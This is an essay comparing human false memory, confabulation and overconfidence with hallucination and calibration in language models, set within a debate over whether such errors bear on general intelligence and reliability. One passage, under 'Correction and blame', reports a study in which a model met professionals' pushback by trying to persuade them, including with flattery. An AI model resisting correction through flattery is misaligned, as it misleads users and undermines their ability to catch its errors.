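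Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about artworks and research papers, some real but little known and others made up. The models were more likely to guess about the obscure real works and to decline questions about the invented ones. The researchers suggest that the training text contains enough about an obscure work to encourage a guess but too little to support a right answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku made the same kind of mistake when Karpathy's familiar name led it to credit him with a paper he hadn't written.

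If searching follows the same pattern, a model will skip the search most often when the subject is only partly familiar, which is when it most needs to search. Reasoning before answering may help. GPT-5.2-thinking declined to answer significantly more often than GPT-5.2 without reasoning, especially on the obscure works, although the DeepSeek models showed the opposite trend. A model that can detect these gaps could use the same signal to decide when to search, though declining to answer is not the same as searching.

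## Human false memory, confabulation and overconfidence

The requirement would rule out ordinary adults if they could not tell what they know from what merely seems plausible. Psychologists have found many situations in which people can't, and several of the resulting errors closely resemble those of language models. But the most famous experiments were designed to mislead participants, and people do much better when nobody is trying to fool them.

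### Remembering what never happened

A short list of words can create a false memory. In *Creating False Memories*, Roediger and McDermott (1995) read students lists of 12 words and asked them to write down the ones they remembered, without guessing. Each list was made up of words related to one missing word. For example, one list included "bed", "rest" and "awake" but not "sleep". Students wrote down the missing word 40% of the time, and 55% of the time in a second experiment. On a later recognition test in that experiment, they accepted the missing words about as often as words they had heard.

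These errors resemble a model's closed-book errors, in which the model gives something plausible instead of a fact. But the 40% figure depends heavily on which lists are used. Stadler, Roediger and McDermott tested 36 lists in *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, and found that some produced a false memory in at least 60% of people, while others rarely produced one.

Dramatic events can leave false memories too. In 1988 a student at Emory University described how she had learned, more than two years earlier, that the space shuttle Challenger had exploded. She remembered watching television with her roommate when a news flash came on, and she gave every part of this memory the highest confidence rating. But the day after the explosion, she had written that some people walked into her religion class and started talking about it. The chapter *Phantom flashbulbs* (Neisser and Harsch,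 1992) opens with her two accounts.

*Flashbulb Memories as Narrative Tales* (Harsch, 2010) reports that 106 students in the study filled in a questionnaire about 23 hours after the explosion, and 44 of them answered the same questions 32 months later. The researchers gave up to two points each for recalling where the student was, what they were doing and how they heard, plus one for smaller details. The students' average score was 2.95 out of 7, and their average confidence was 4.17 out of 5. Fifteen of the 44 scored 0 or 1, and only 11 remembered filling in the first questionnaire.

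Six months later, Harsch interviewed 40 of the students again and showed them their original answers. None of them recovered the lost memory. One student, who had first heard the news on a radio, said, "God, I don't remember having a radio!" Another preferred to believe that he had rushed the first questionnaire and made mistakes.

Neisser and Harsch suspected that many students were remembering a real moment, such as watching the coverage later that day, and mistaking it for the moment they first heard the news. The share of students whose account centred on television rose from 21% to 45%. A later study of memories of the 11 September 2001 attacks, described in Yale Alumni Magazine's *Not so total recall*, also found that people remember such events no more accurately than ordinary ones.

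In the Challenger study, confidence did little to distinguish accurate students from inaccurate ones. In the interviews, its correlation with accuracy was 0.29, which could easily be chance in a group of 40. However, the requirement is about whether one person is surer of her true memories than of her false ones, and we can't tell from this result because it compares different students, each recalling a single event.

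Experimenters can also implant a childhood memory. In 1995 Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell gave 24 people short accounts of four events from their childhood, all supposedly from a relative. Three of the events were real, but the fourth, getting lost in a shopping mall at about the age of five, was invented. By the end of the interviews, a quarter of the participants remembered at least part of the invented event. Gillian Murphy and colleagues repeated the experiment with 123 people in 2023, and 35% reported a false memory.

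A model that describes Napoleon's strategy in South Africa likewise builds on a false claim that someone else supplied. The participants had more reason to believe the story, since it seemed to come from a relative who knew them as children. Many children do get lost, so some participants may have adapted a real memory. In both experiments, most people did not come to remember the event.

### Claiming to know invented terms

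In studies of over-claiming, researchers ask people how well they know each term on a list that includes some invented ones. The psychologist David Dunning wrote in 2014 that about 90% of people in one such study claimed some knowledge of at least one of nine invented terms. His examples of invented terms include "plates of parallax" and "cholarine".

The figure sounds worse than it is because each person was asked about nine invented terms. Someone with a 23% chance of claiming to know any given one would claim at least one of the nine about 90% of the time. Ticking "slightly familiar" is also a much weaker claim than giving a definition. Many of these people would presumably have declined to explain what cholarine is, whereas a language model that makes the same mistake may describe its chemistry in detail.

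Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and Dunning showed in 2015 that some of these claims come from people's sense that they know a subject well. People who thought they knew a lot about personal finance claimed more knowledge of invented financial terms, such as "pre-rated stocks". The pattern persisted when the researchers warned people that some of the terms did not exist. In another experiment, an easy geography quiz made people feel knowledgeable, and they were then more likely to claim that they knew of towns that don't exist.

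These people seem to have judged what they knew partly by what someone with their expertise ought to know. Claude 3.5 Haiku made a similar mistake when it relied on the familiarity of Andrej Karpathy's name. Expertise and familiarity are reasonable guides to what a person or model can answer, but they fail predictably at the edges of fairly familiar subjects.

### Invented reasons

People also give false explanations of their own choices. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive one. On some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed no more than 26% of the swaps. The rest of the time they explained a choice they hadn't made, and some mentioned features that only the rejected face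 had, such as earrings.

Michael Gazzaniga's split-brain patients are a more extreme case. He and Joseph LeDoux showed the left half of one patient's brain, which controlled speech, a chicken's claw, and showed the right half a snowy scene. The patient then pointed to matching pictures, a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. Asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The half of his brain that controlled speech had not seen the snow, so he explained the shovel using only what that half had seen.

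One experiment allows a rough comparison with models. *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) tested 19 models on whether they could tell photographs from AI-generated portraits, and compared their results with those of 1,667 adults who had done the same task. The models also gave a reason for each verdict. Those that mentioned overly smooth skin were right 24 percentage points more often than usual when the portrait was AI-generated, but 78 points less often when it was a real photograph. The models mostly mentioned smooth skin when they had decided that a portrait was AI-generated, whether or not it was.

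People chose their reasons from a checklist at the end. Of nine visual clues, only skin texture was associated with better accuracy after adjusting for age, sex and device, so most of the human explanations were not much use either. About 49% of people said they relied partly on feeling or intuition, while the models' explanations never mentioned either. The method may partly explain this difference, since the checklist offered people that option and the models had to write their own sentence.

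### Sources that do not support the claim

Scientists regularly cite papers for things the papers don't contain. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that had checked about 32,000 references in medical writing against their sources. They estimate that 16.9% were wrong and that 8.0% seriously misrepresented the source. One of the older studies found that authors had claimed immediate memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and cited sources that didn't mention the syndrome. An example of a minor error was writing "42 patients" when the original had 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

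An earlier review by the same researchers, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), put the total at 25.4%. The new figure is lower because it corrects for studies that counted each source once even if an article cited it several times. With the same correction, the older studies give 17.0%. Baethge and Jergas found no improvement in quotation accuracy since the 1980s.

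Language models with search did worse than this in tests by Fan and colleagues, where the cited sources failed to support about 30% to 50% of the claims on research questions. The comparison is partly unfair to the models, because the medical authors had months to write, and editors and referees to catch mistakes. But some of the medical studies also used a stricter standard, counting it as an error to cite a review article instead of the original research.

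*Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* quotes a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, who warned that the sources behind medical claims may be "occasionally even imaginary". Without search, Claude Opus 4.5 gave wrong or non-existent references far more often than occasionally, though search removed most of them.

Quotation errors are also weak evidence about self-knowledge, because an author who misreports a paper could have opened it and checked. The errors show that trained people, writing with care about their own field, often don't check their sources even though they can.

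### What people get right when nobody sets a trap

Most experiments on false memory are designed to produce errors. Diamond, Armson and Levine (2020), in *The Truth Is Out There*, instead arranged two real events whose details they could verify: an audio-guided art tour and a session in which hospital staff had a respiratory mask fitted. Afterwards they asked participants to describe everything they could remember, without using leading questions or misleading information. Discover's *The Surprising Accuracy of Memory* reports that there were 74 participants.

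*How accurate is our memory?*, a TheScienceBreaker article by one of the researchers, reports that 93% to 95% of the details people gave were correct, even for older people and for memories up to two years old. Memory scientists and other academics had expected more than half the details to be wrong. Still, 76% of participants made at least one small error.

People achieved this accuracy by leaving most things out. The Association for Psychological Science reports that even at best, participants recalled only about a quarter of the experience. Suppose someone correctly recalls 25 of an event's 100 details. If 94% of the details she gives are correct, she also gives between one and two wrong ones, and leaves out the other 75. Her wrong details are then about 2% of everything she didn't get right, which is the way a model's hallucination rate is counted.

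That 2% is flattering, because she chose what to talk about. A model would also look better if it could write only about the parts of a subject it knew. But people normally have this freedom, and they seem to use it well. Nobody had told the participants that they would be penalized for errors.

Asher Koriat and Morris Goldsmith tested the same skill more directly in 1996. They had people answer every question in a general-knowledge test and rate their confidence in each answer. The participants then took the test again, but this time they could leave questions blank, and they won money for right answers and lost money for wrong ones. They left out almost exactly the answers they had little confidence in. When the penalty was larger, they answered fewer questions and got a larger share of them right.

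Kumaran and colleagues used much the same design in their abstention experiment on GPT-4o, and the model also tended to withhold answers in which it had little confidence. The human results come from a longer debate about what counts as a good memory. *Toward a Psychology of Memory Accuracy* (Koriat, Goldsmith and Pansky, 2000) describes how researchers shifted from measuring how much people remember to measuring how well their memories match the facts.

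### How sure people are

People are often too sure of their answers. In 1977 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people general-knowledge questions, then asked them how likely each answer was to be right. When people said they were certain, they were wrong roughly a fifth of the time. Many were confident enough to accept bets on their judgments.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also found a "hard-easy effect", in which people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) say the simplest explanation is that confidence follows difficulty only loosely. For example, if Anna is 75% confident on every test she takes, she is underconfident by 15 points on an easy test where she gets 90% right, and overconfident by 20 points on a hard one where she gets 55% right.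 A researcher could therefore make her look underconfident or overconfident by choosing easier or harder questions.

In a 1991 experiment, Gerd Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting asked people in Germany which of two cities had more inhabitants. When the researchers chose the cities at random, people's average overconfidence in their answers almost disappeared. It returned with ordinary general-knowledge questions, probably because quiz writers favor questions whose obvious answer is wrong.

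Practice with quick feedback also improves people's calibration a great deal. Studies of American weather forecasters in the 1970s found that when they gave an 80% chance of rain, it rained about 80% of the time. Poor calibration is common in people, but they can learn to do better, at least in one subject. Developers use the same kind of feedback when they reward a model for stating its confidence accurately.

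### People and models take the same tests

Several research groups have given people and models the same confidence tests. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) reports five such studies, using versions of ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Gemini, and Claude that were available free between late 2023 and March 2025. The people and models predicted American football results and Oscar winners, guessed what quick sketches showed, and answered two kinds of trivia questions.

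The table covers the first four. The last two columns show how often a person or model was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one, averaged over individual people or over repeated runs of each model. Confidence assigned at random would give 50%.

| | People's accuracy | Accuracy from guessing | People's confidence was higher when right | Models' confidence was higher when right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
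| Football results | 61% | 50% | 62% | 61–62% |
| Oscar winners | 41% | 20% | 68% | 63–79% |
| Sketches | 62% | Close to 0% | 83% | 77–83% |
| Trivia | 52% | 50% | 55% | 57–66% |

On the trivia questions, three of the four models did significantly better than people. Cash and colleagues conclude that people were worse at judging their own answers, but the second and third columns suggest another explanation. The questions were so obscure that people did barely better than a coin toss. If every answer is a guess, people have no way to tell which ones are right. The models knew some of the answers, so they could tell those from guesses. People did judge their overall performance very accurately. Before the main round, they predicted that they would get 11.15 of the 22 questions right, and they got 11.52.

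The sketches are a fairer test, because people recognised many of them. People and models were about equally good at ranking their answers on this test, but one model badly misjudged its overall performance. On average, Gemini 1.5 Flash predicted that it would recognise about 10 of 20 sketches, recognised fewer than one, and afterwards estimated that it had recognised more than 14. People predicted 13.1, recognised 12.4 and afterwards estimated 12.9.

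Gemini's confidence was still higher for its few right answers than for its wrong ones, though this excludes 11 of its 30 runs, which had no right answers. A system can evidently rank its answers well without accurately estimating how many are wrong. Ranking is enough to choose which answers to drop first, but not to decide how many to drop.

Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a university article about the research, reports that only people adjusted their estimates after seeing how a task had gone. This was true of the sketches, but in the trivia study both Claude models judged their scores more accurately afterwards, while people became too pessimistic and estimated fewer right answers than guessing would give.

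Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, without a human group, and found the hard-easy effect also seen in people. On average, the models were 88% confident and 79% right. In one test, they predicted how long a person of a given age and sex would live, and estimated the chance that the prediction was within a certain number of years of the truth. For the narrowest range, the models' average confidence was 34%, although the real chance was just under 10%.

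The lifespan test also shows how quickly this is changing. The confidence of Claude Haiku 3, an older model without extra reasoning, hardly changed as the questions became harder, so its overconfidence grew almost exactly as fast as their difficulty. The typical gap between confidence and accuracy was about 4 percentage points for models that reason before answering, compared with 15 for the others. An earlier paper, *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, found that the confidence of three older models responded less to difficulty than people's does.

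The newest models in the portrait experiment continue this trend. In June 2026, most of the models Sunwhi Kim's team tested were overconfident, one by 29 percentage points. Of the models released in July, GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, and Claude Fable 5 was underconfident by about 6 points. Both were also more accurate than people in their twenties when the researchers averaged over several sets of example images.

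In that paper's title, calibration refers to the balance between two kinds of error, not to how well confidence matches accuracy. People were about equally likely to mistake a photograph for an AI image and an AI image for a photograph, while Fable 5 identified every AI image but also rejected 23% of the real photographs. The experiment can't show whether people or models judge their own confidence better, because it measured each person's confidence once, after the whole session, and each model's on every portrait. Judging faces is also a test of perception, so the results are weak evidence about whether the same models know which facts they have learned.

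These experiments don't support the claim that people can judge their own answers and models can't. Even models from 2023 to 2025 usually ranked their answers about as well as people did, and *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* found that both experts and models were more likely to be right when they were more confident. People's clearest advantage is in knowing roughly how well they did on a task, but the evidence for that comes mainly from older models. None of the tests gave people or models the option of saying nothing, which Diamond's and Koriat's participants had when they did so well.

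### Signals the brain does not use

One of Scott Alexander's readers cited brain-imaging studies that show where true and false memories differ in the brain. In the first, by Roberto Cabeza and colleagues, people heard lists of related words and later decided in a brain scanner which words they had heard. They said they had heard many related words that were not on the lists. Part of the hippocampus, a structure essential for forming memories, responded to true and false memories alike. A neighbouring area responded more strongly to words people had really heard.

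Scott Slotnick and Daniel Schacter found a similar difference with abstract shapes in 2004. People sometimes said they had seen a shape when they had only seen similar ones. Brain areas that handle the first stages of vision were more active during true memories than false ones, while areas that handle later stages were about equally active during both.

These differences are averages over many memories and several people, so nobody could use them to check a single recollection. The participants couldn't use them either, or they would have rejected more of the false memories. As with Anna's habit of pressing harder with her pencil when she knows an answer, the information exists but the person can't use it. So when a model fails to use a signal of this kind, it is failing in a way that healthy people also do.

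### Korsakoff's syndrome and the requirement

If a person could lose the ability to recognise false memories and remain generally intelligent, then general intelligence would not require that ability. Patients with Korsakoff's syndrome seem close to being such a case. In this syndrome, a severe lack of vitamin B1, usually after years of heavy drinking, damages parts of the brain that memory depends on. Patients have great difficulty forming new memories, and many confabulate, especially in the early stages.

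The Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff described such patients in the late 1880s. One who had been in bed for two months might report having taken a ride into town the day before. Yet he could draw correct conclusions, make witty remarks and play chess, and a visitor might talk to him for some time before noticing that anything was wrong. Modern patients often get average scores on standard intelligence tests but do very badly on memory tests.

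Some patients who confabulate sincerely state falsehoods about their own lives and can't tell them from real memories, but still score normally on intelligence tests. This is the case against requiring reliable self-monitoring for general intelligence, since anyone who accepts those scores as evidence of general intelligence would have to accept that people can have it without such monitoring.

One objection is that these patients are seriously impaired. Many can't live independently, because they forget whether they have eaten, taken their medicine or left the stove on. An intelligence test doesn't reveal this, since it lasts an hour or two and the examiner supplies most of the information. Such a patient also wouldn't match a well-educated adult on the test Hendrycks and colleagues designed, which includes tasks that require storing new memories. A normal IQ therefore doesn't show that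 someone meets the standards researchers propose for AGI.

This reply defeats the counterexample but doesn't establish the requirement. The patients have lost both the ability to form memories and the ability to recognise false ones, and the first loss alone may explain why they need care. Henry Molaison had an operation for epilepsy in 1953 that left him almost unable to form lasting new memories. His measured intelligence was above average, and he generally said that he didn't remember instead of inventing an answer, but he still needed other people to look after him for the rest of his life.

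Patients who act on their confabulations are better evidence for the requirement. The neurologist Armin Schnider describes a woman who was convinced that she had to leave the hospital to feed her baby, who was in fact over 30 years old. She was in danger because she mistook an old memory for the present situation and set out to act on it, whereas forgetting alone would have left her unsure where her child was. She also had a severe memory disorder, so even her case doesn't isolate the loss of self-monitoring.

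It is also unclear how much of their self-monitoring confabulating patients have lost. Some confabulate only about their own lives and answer general-knowledge questions normally. Michael Kopelman found in 1987 that when Korsakoff patients tried to recall a story, they made errors like those of healthy people who had heard it a week earlier. Such patients may monitor themselves normally but have very poor memories. If so, they are not examples of intelligence without self-monitoring, and they neither refute the claim that general intelligence requires it nor do much to support it.

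## How reliable a general agent must be

People misremember, invent reasons for their choices and overrate their own answers, yet nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. The parity argument asks for the same treatment for machines. It has three premises:

1. People are generally intelligent.
2. People make confident errors.
3. Machines should have to meet the same standard as people.

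If all three are true, making confident errors can't by itself disqualify a machine. Making them too often still could, just as a learner who stalls at every junction fails the driving test even though every good driver has stalled a car. The argument refutes critics who think that no general intelligence ever states a falsehood with confidence. A more careful critic only requires a machine to tell knowledge from guesswork about as well as a typical adult does. To answer that critic, defenders need a fourth premise, that models' errors are no worse than people's in the respects that matter.

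### What Amodei and Hinton claim

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, came close to asserting the fourth premise in May 2025, when he said at the company's first developer conference that models "probably hallucinate less than humans" but in more surprising ways. According to BusinessGhana's *AI models hallucinate less than humans*, a repost of TechCrunch's report, his larger point was that hallucination does not limit Anthropic's path to AGI. TechCrunch also reported his version of the third premise, which was that broadcasters, politicians and people in every profession make mistakes, so a machine's mistakes do not count against its intelligence. He repeated the comparison with humans at the VivaTech conference in Paris, and Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025) describes it as a claim about well-defined factual settings.

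Amodei offered a suspicion rather than a measurement, and said that the answer depends on how you measure. Some measurements from that time count against his suspicion. OpenAI's o4-mini, released a month earlier, answered 75% of SimpleQA questions wrongly, although it could decline to answer. It is hard to believe that a typical adult would answer so many of these obscure questions wrongly instead of declining.

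Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, compares hallucination in language models to human memory. In 2023 he told *MIT Technology Review* that confabulation is "a signature of human memory" and that language models do something just like it. On this view, both people and models reconstruct a plausible account each time rather than retrieve a stored one. Experiments support this description of human memory. But Hinton added that people usually confabulate more or less correctly, while computers need more practice, conceding that the models of 2023 were worse at it.

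### More frequent, or just more surprising

Whether models make confident errors more often than people depends heavily on the questions. A typical adult asked for the heating value of coal coke will say she has no idea. Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% of such expert questions right and about 12% wrong, so the adult may well give fewer wrong answers than the model, simply because she knows too little to attempt the questions.

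A fairer comparison would give a person and a model different but equally difficult questions, with each set chosen so that its recipient gets about 60% right. Researchers would let both decline to answer and count the confident errors. A model that did worse than the person would be worse at recognising its own guesses, not just more willing to answer questions on unfamiliar subjects. The result would apply only to that model, and its successor might do better.

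Amodei's remark about surprising errors raises a different objection, that such errors are dangerous partly because people look for the mistakes they expect from their colleagues. A tired lawyer may give the wrong year for a real case, but in *Mata v. Avianca* ChatGPT invented at least six decisions, complete with quotations and internal citations. Until recently, few lawyers expected a colleague to cite a case that didn't exist.

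Surprising errors are a good reason to check a model's work differently from a person's. They are weaker evidence about intelligence, because people find an error surprising when they wouldn't make it themselves. A creature that never forgot anything would be surprised to see a person walk into a kitchen and forget why. A kind of error matters to whether a model is generally intelligent when it shows that the model lacks an ordinary ability people have. Inventing six court cases might show this if the model could not tell them from real ones.

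### Failing in predictable places

Two agents with the same success rate can deserve very different amounts of trust. Suppose each completes 60% of its tasks. The first always succeeds at the same 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails at the other 40. The second has a 60% chance of success on each attempt at any task. A manager can use the first agent safely by giving it only the tasks it can do, but choosing tasks this way doesn't make the second safe to use.

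Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, turn this difference into a number. They run each task several times, and if *p* is the share of runs that succeed, the agent's consistency on that task is

(2*p* − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The first agent above therefore has an average consistency of 1 and the second has 0.04, though they are equally accurate.

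Consistency is one of four groups of measures in the paper, along with robustness, predictability and safety. Robustness is how well the agent maintains its accuracy when an instruction is reworded, a tool breaks or the data format changes. Predictability is how well its confidence matches its success. Safety depends on how often it breaks rules and how much harm results.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks that involved web browsing and files, and on 26 simulated customer-service tasks. Each model attempted each task five times. Over that period, accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability improved only a little, and barely at all on the assistant tasks. The models handled tool errors well, but many still had trouble when an instruction was rephrased.

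The results on confidence are the most relevant to this requirement. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. But a model can be well calibrated on average while giving every task the same 70% confidence, which wouldn't help anyone identify the failures. So the researchers also tested how reliably each model gave higher confidence to its successes than to its failures. Recent models had generally improved at this on the customer-service tasks but not on the assistant tasks, where some of the newest were worse than their predecessors.

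Critics can fairly cite this as evidence that better models don't automatically become better judges of their own work. The study doesn't show how models compare with people, because it had no human group. A person who did the same 165 tasks five times would also get varying results, and might be just as poor at telling which tasks they had failed. Stronger models have also since succeeded the newest ones tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

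Inconsistency is sometimes useful. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a brainstorming tool should produce different ideas each time, and that an agent that explores several routes may cope better with obstacles. In their tests, smaller models were often more consistent than larger ones, possibly because the larger ones had more ways to approach a task. It would be odd to consider the smaller models closer to general intelligence because they were more consistent.

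### Correction and blame

A person who makes a mistake can usually take correction. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a Harvard study in which professionals at Boston Consulting Group tried to expose mistakes in a model's output. The more they pushed back, the more the model tried to persuade them, for example with flattery. The article also mentions the opposite failure, where a chatbot immediately admits it was wrong and then makes another error. A model that does either regardless of whether the user is right shows little self-monitoring.

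People don't always do better. When the court and opposing counsel challenged the invented cases in *Mata*, the attorneys at first stood by them. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, they also submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had generated too. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two attorneys and their firm $5,000, and criticised them for defending the cases instead of promptly correcting the record.

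A more durable difference between a human colleague and a model is that the colleague may remember a correction the next day. A model with no lasting memory starts the next conversation unchanged and may repeat the mistake. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends that anyone testing a system that acts on the world or retains memory also measure its recoverability, meaning how well it recovers from a failure. Poor recovery would count against calling an agent general, but as a weakness in learning, because an agent that forgets every correction may still know exactly which of its current answers are guesses.

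Another objection is that people answer for their errors and models don't. Rabanser and colleagues describe an Air Canada customer who asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling to a funeral. The chatbot wrongly told him he could claim the discount after travelling. When he sued, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, for which it was not responsible. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay damages.

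Somebody other than the chatbot answered for that error, then. Accountability matters a great deal to customers, but it is a poor test of intelligence because it depends on a person's relation to others. A castaway alone on an island answers to nobody and is as intelligent as before the shipwreck. Accountability can still improve reliability by giving people a reason to be careful. In a memory experiment, volunteers withheld more answers when errors cost them more money. Developers can get some of the same effect by penalising wrong answers in training, even if the model has no sense of responsibility.

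### Marcus's reply

Marcus rejects the third premise. People say false things because they lie, misremember, fail to think, take drugs or suffer from mental disorders, and nobody wants AGI to reproduce all that. He adds, rightly, that human errors do not fix the limitations of current AI.

But the parity argument is only that errors are compatible with general intelligence. Errors can still be harmful, and developers need not copy them. A project can aim for more than a word's definition requires. A car company may aim to build a car that never breaks down, but a car that breaks down twice a year is still a car. When Marcus says what the goal of AGI should be, he is mostly talking about which machines would be useful enough to be worth building.

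Marcus could answer that reliability is part of intelligence, since an agent that acts on falsehoods will miss its goals. But the same argument applies to people, whose errors would make them less intelligent too, so reliability becomes a matter of degree. A critic who sets the minimum reliability for general intelligence above the human level has to say that people are not generally intelligent, and Marcus doesn't say that. A machine as reliable as people would be reliable enough to meet his 2022 definition.

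Marcus also argues that models' errors come from a different process than people's. Two clocks can both be five minutes fast today, one because somebody set it wrongly and the other because it gains a minute a day, but they will show different times next week. Similarly, a model and a person with equal error rates on today's test may have different error rates on new tasks, so the process behind the errors is evidence about how each will do elsewhere. If a model keeps matching people on new tasks as well, a separate argument is needed to show that its process disqualifies it.

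Resembling people proves little in a model's favour. Quattrociocchi and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues counted success on the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, as evidence of AGI. Quattrociocchi and colleagues object that programs such as Eugene Goostman have reportedly passed by exploiting conversational cues and the gullibility of non-expert judges. A machine could do well on such a test by making human-looking mistakes. The parity argument holds only if models monitor their knowledge as well as people do, whether or not their mistakes look human.

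### How often people err at work

Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. As Rabanser and colleagues point out, an AI agent has no fixed job or conditions, and people often disagree about what counts as a failure. So no single percentage can describe how reliable a general agent must be. The same is true of people, so engineers estimate a separate human error rate for each kind of task.

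Nuclear engineers needed such estimates to calculate the risk of accidents. The figures below come from the US government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 and from HEART, a method that the British ergonomist J. C. Williams published in 1986.

| Task | Estimated chance of error | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, highly practised task under excellent conditions, with time to correct errors | 0.04% | HEART |
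| Routine, practised, rapid task that needs little skill | 2% | HEART |
| Simple arithmetic, checked but not redone on a fresh sheet | 3% | Reactor Safety Study |
| Fairly simple task done rapidly or with little attention | 9% | HEART |
| Inspector overlooks an error that someone else made | 10% | Reactor Safety Study |
| Complex task that needs much understanding and skill | 16% | HEART |
| Unfamiliar task done at speed, with no real idea of the consequences | 55% | HEART |

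Bad conditions raise these rates. In HEART, a shortage of time can multiply the error rate by up to 11. If an assessor judges that 40% of the full effect applies, the multiplier is 1 + (11 − 1) × 0.4 = 5, so the error rate for a routine task rises from 2% to 10%.

The estimates rest partly on expert judgment, and engineers designed them for places like control rooms. They also include slips that people notice a second later, such as reaching for the wrong switch. So they measure how often people err, not how often people err while sure they are right, and they aren't directly comparable to a hallucination rate.

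Building spreadsheets is closer to the work people now give language models. The information-systems researcher Raymond Panko reviewed experiments and audits and concluded that even carefully developed spreadsheets contain errors in 1% or more of their formula cells. A large spreadsheet can therefore hold dozens of mistakes that its competent author never noticed.

### Three standards

People who argue about reliability often use different standards of comparison: a typical adult, a professional working in their own field, or a machine whose failure could kill people.

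| Standard | What the agent would have to match | Who would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Typical adult | The median adult on the same tasks, with the same tools | About half of adults on any one ability |
| Competent professional | Trained people in their own field, with their usual references and checks | Professionals, in their own field |
| Machine built for safety | For aircraft, about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours | Nobody |

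Rabanser and colleagues cite the target US regulators use in aviation, which is no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The target applies to aircraft systems with backups, not to the pilot. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no pilot could demonstrate such a record. Anyone who regards pilots as generally intelligent therefore cannot consistently make it a condition of general intelligence. It may still be the right condition for letting a system fly an aeroplane.

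Requiring professional reliability in medicine, tax, plumbing and everything else at once would again exclude everyone, since a good surgeon may give terrible tax advice. A machine could reasonably be required to meet the professional standard for a particular job, or for a high tier on a scale of capability, such as Google DeepMind's "Expert" level. Professional work is also far from perfect. About 17% of the references in medical articles misreport their sources, even after editors and referees have read the articles.

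Professionals reach their usual standard partly because other people review their drafts and repeat their calculations. A fair test would give the model comparable help, but when a reviewer catches an error, the test shows little about whether the model could have caught it alone.

To count as generally intelligent, a model should at least match a typical adult, because both sides accept ordinary adults as an example of general intelligence. For self-knowledge, the model would have to separate its right answers from its guesses about as well as an adult does on questions that are equally hard for each of them. People who want a higher standard for a machine meant to run a company or a laboratory are asking for reliability, which is a different quality. An agent's intelligence doesn't depend on whether someone reviews its work, but the reliability it needs does. Rabanser and colleagues note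 that an agent that completes 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant while a person reviews its work, but unacceptable when it acts alone.

### A hundred claims in a row

Long tasks make small error rates matter. Suppose an agent writes a report with 100 factual claims, and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are right is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. If a checker then catches and corrects nine errors in ten, the error rate falls to 0.1% and the chance of a perfect report rises to about 90%. In general, with error rate *e*, *n* claims and a checker that catches a share *d* of the errors,

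chance that everything is right = (1 − *e*(1 − *d*))ⁿ

| Error rate per claim | 10 claims, unchecked | 100 claims, unchecked | 100 claims, checker catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | 61% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 99% |

The same calculation applies to people. If someone makes an error in 1% of formulas, and the errors are independent, a spreadsheet with 100 formulas has a 37% chance of being error-free. A checker like the inspector in the nuclear table would miss one in ten of the errors. Human organisations complete long tasks despite error rates like these because they check the work and because many errors turn out not to matter.

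Real errors are often not independent and may cluster. If an agent confuses two companies with similar names in one report out of 100, and gets every claim in that report wrong, its average error rate is still 1%, but 99% of its reports are perfect. If errors were independent, the same error rate would produce far more flawed reports, with only a few errors in each.

Errors can also spread when each step of a calculation uses the result of the one before. Suppose each of 100 steps has a 1% chance of introducing an error, and one wrong step makes all the later ones wrong. The chance of a perfect calculation is 37% whether or not errors spread, but spreading raises the average number of wrong steps from 1 to about 37. Language models also carry their mistakes forward in this way. An agent that notices a mistake early can go back, so self-monitoring matters more in long tasks than in answering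 a single quiz question.

Checkers' mistakes may not be independent either. A second checker that misses one error in ten at random would raise the chance of a perfect report from 90% to 99%, but one that misses the same errors as the first would leave it at 90%.

People also check less when errors become rare. Axios reports a March 2026 study in which service workers' main reason for not checking AI-generated content was that nobody was paying attention to the errors. Suppose a model's error rate falls from 5% to 1%, but its user, who used to catch 90% of the errors, stops checking. The share of all claims that are false and that the user misses then doubles, from 0.5% to 1%.

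### Invented cases in court

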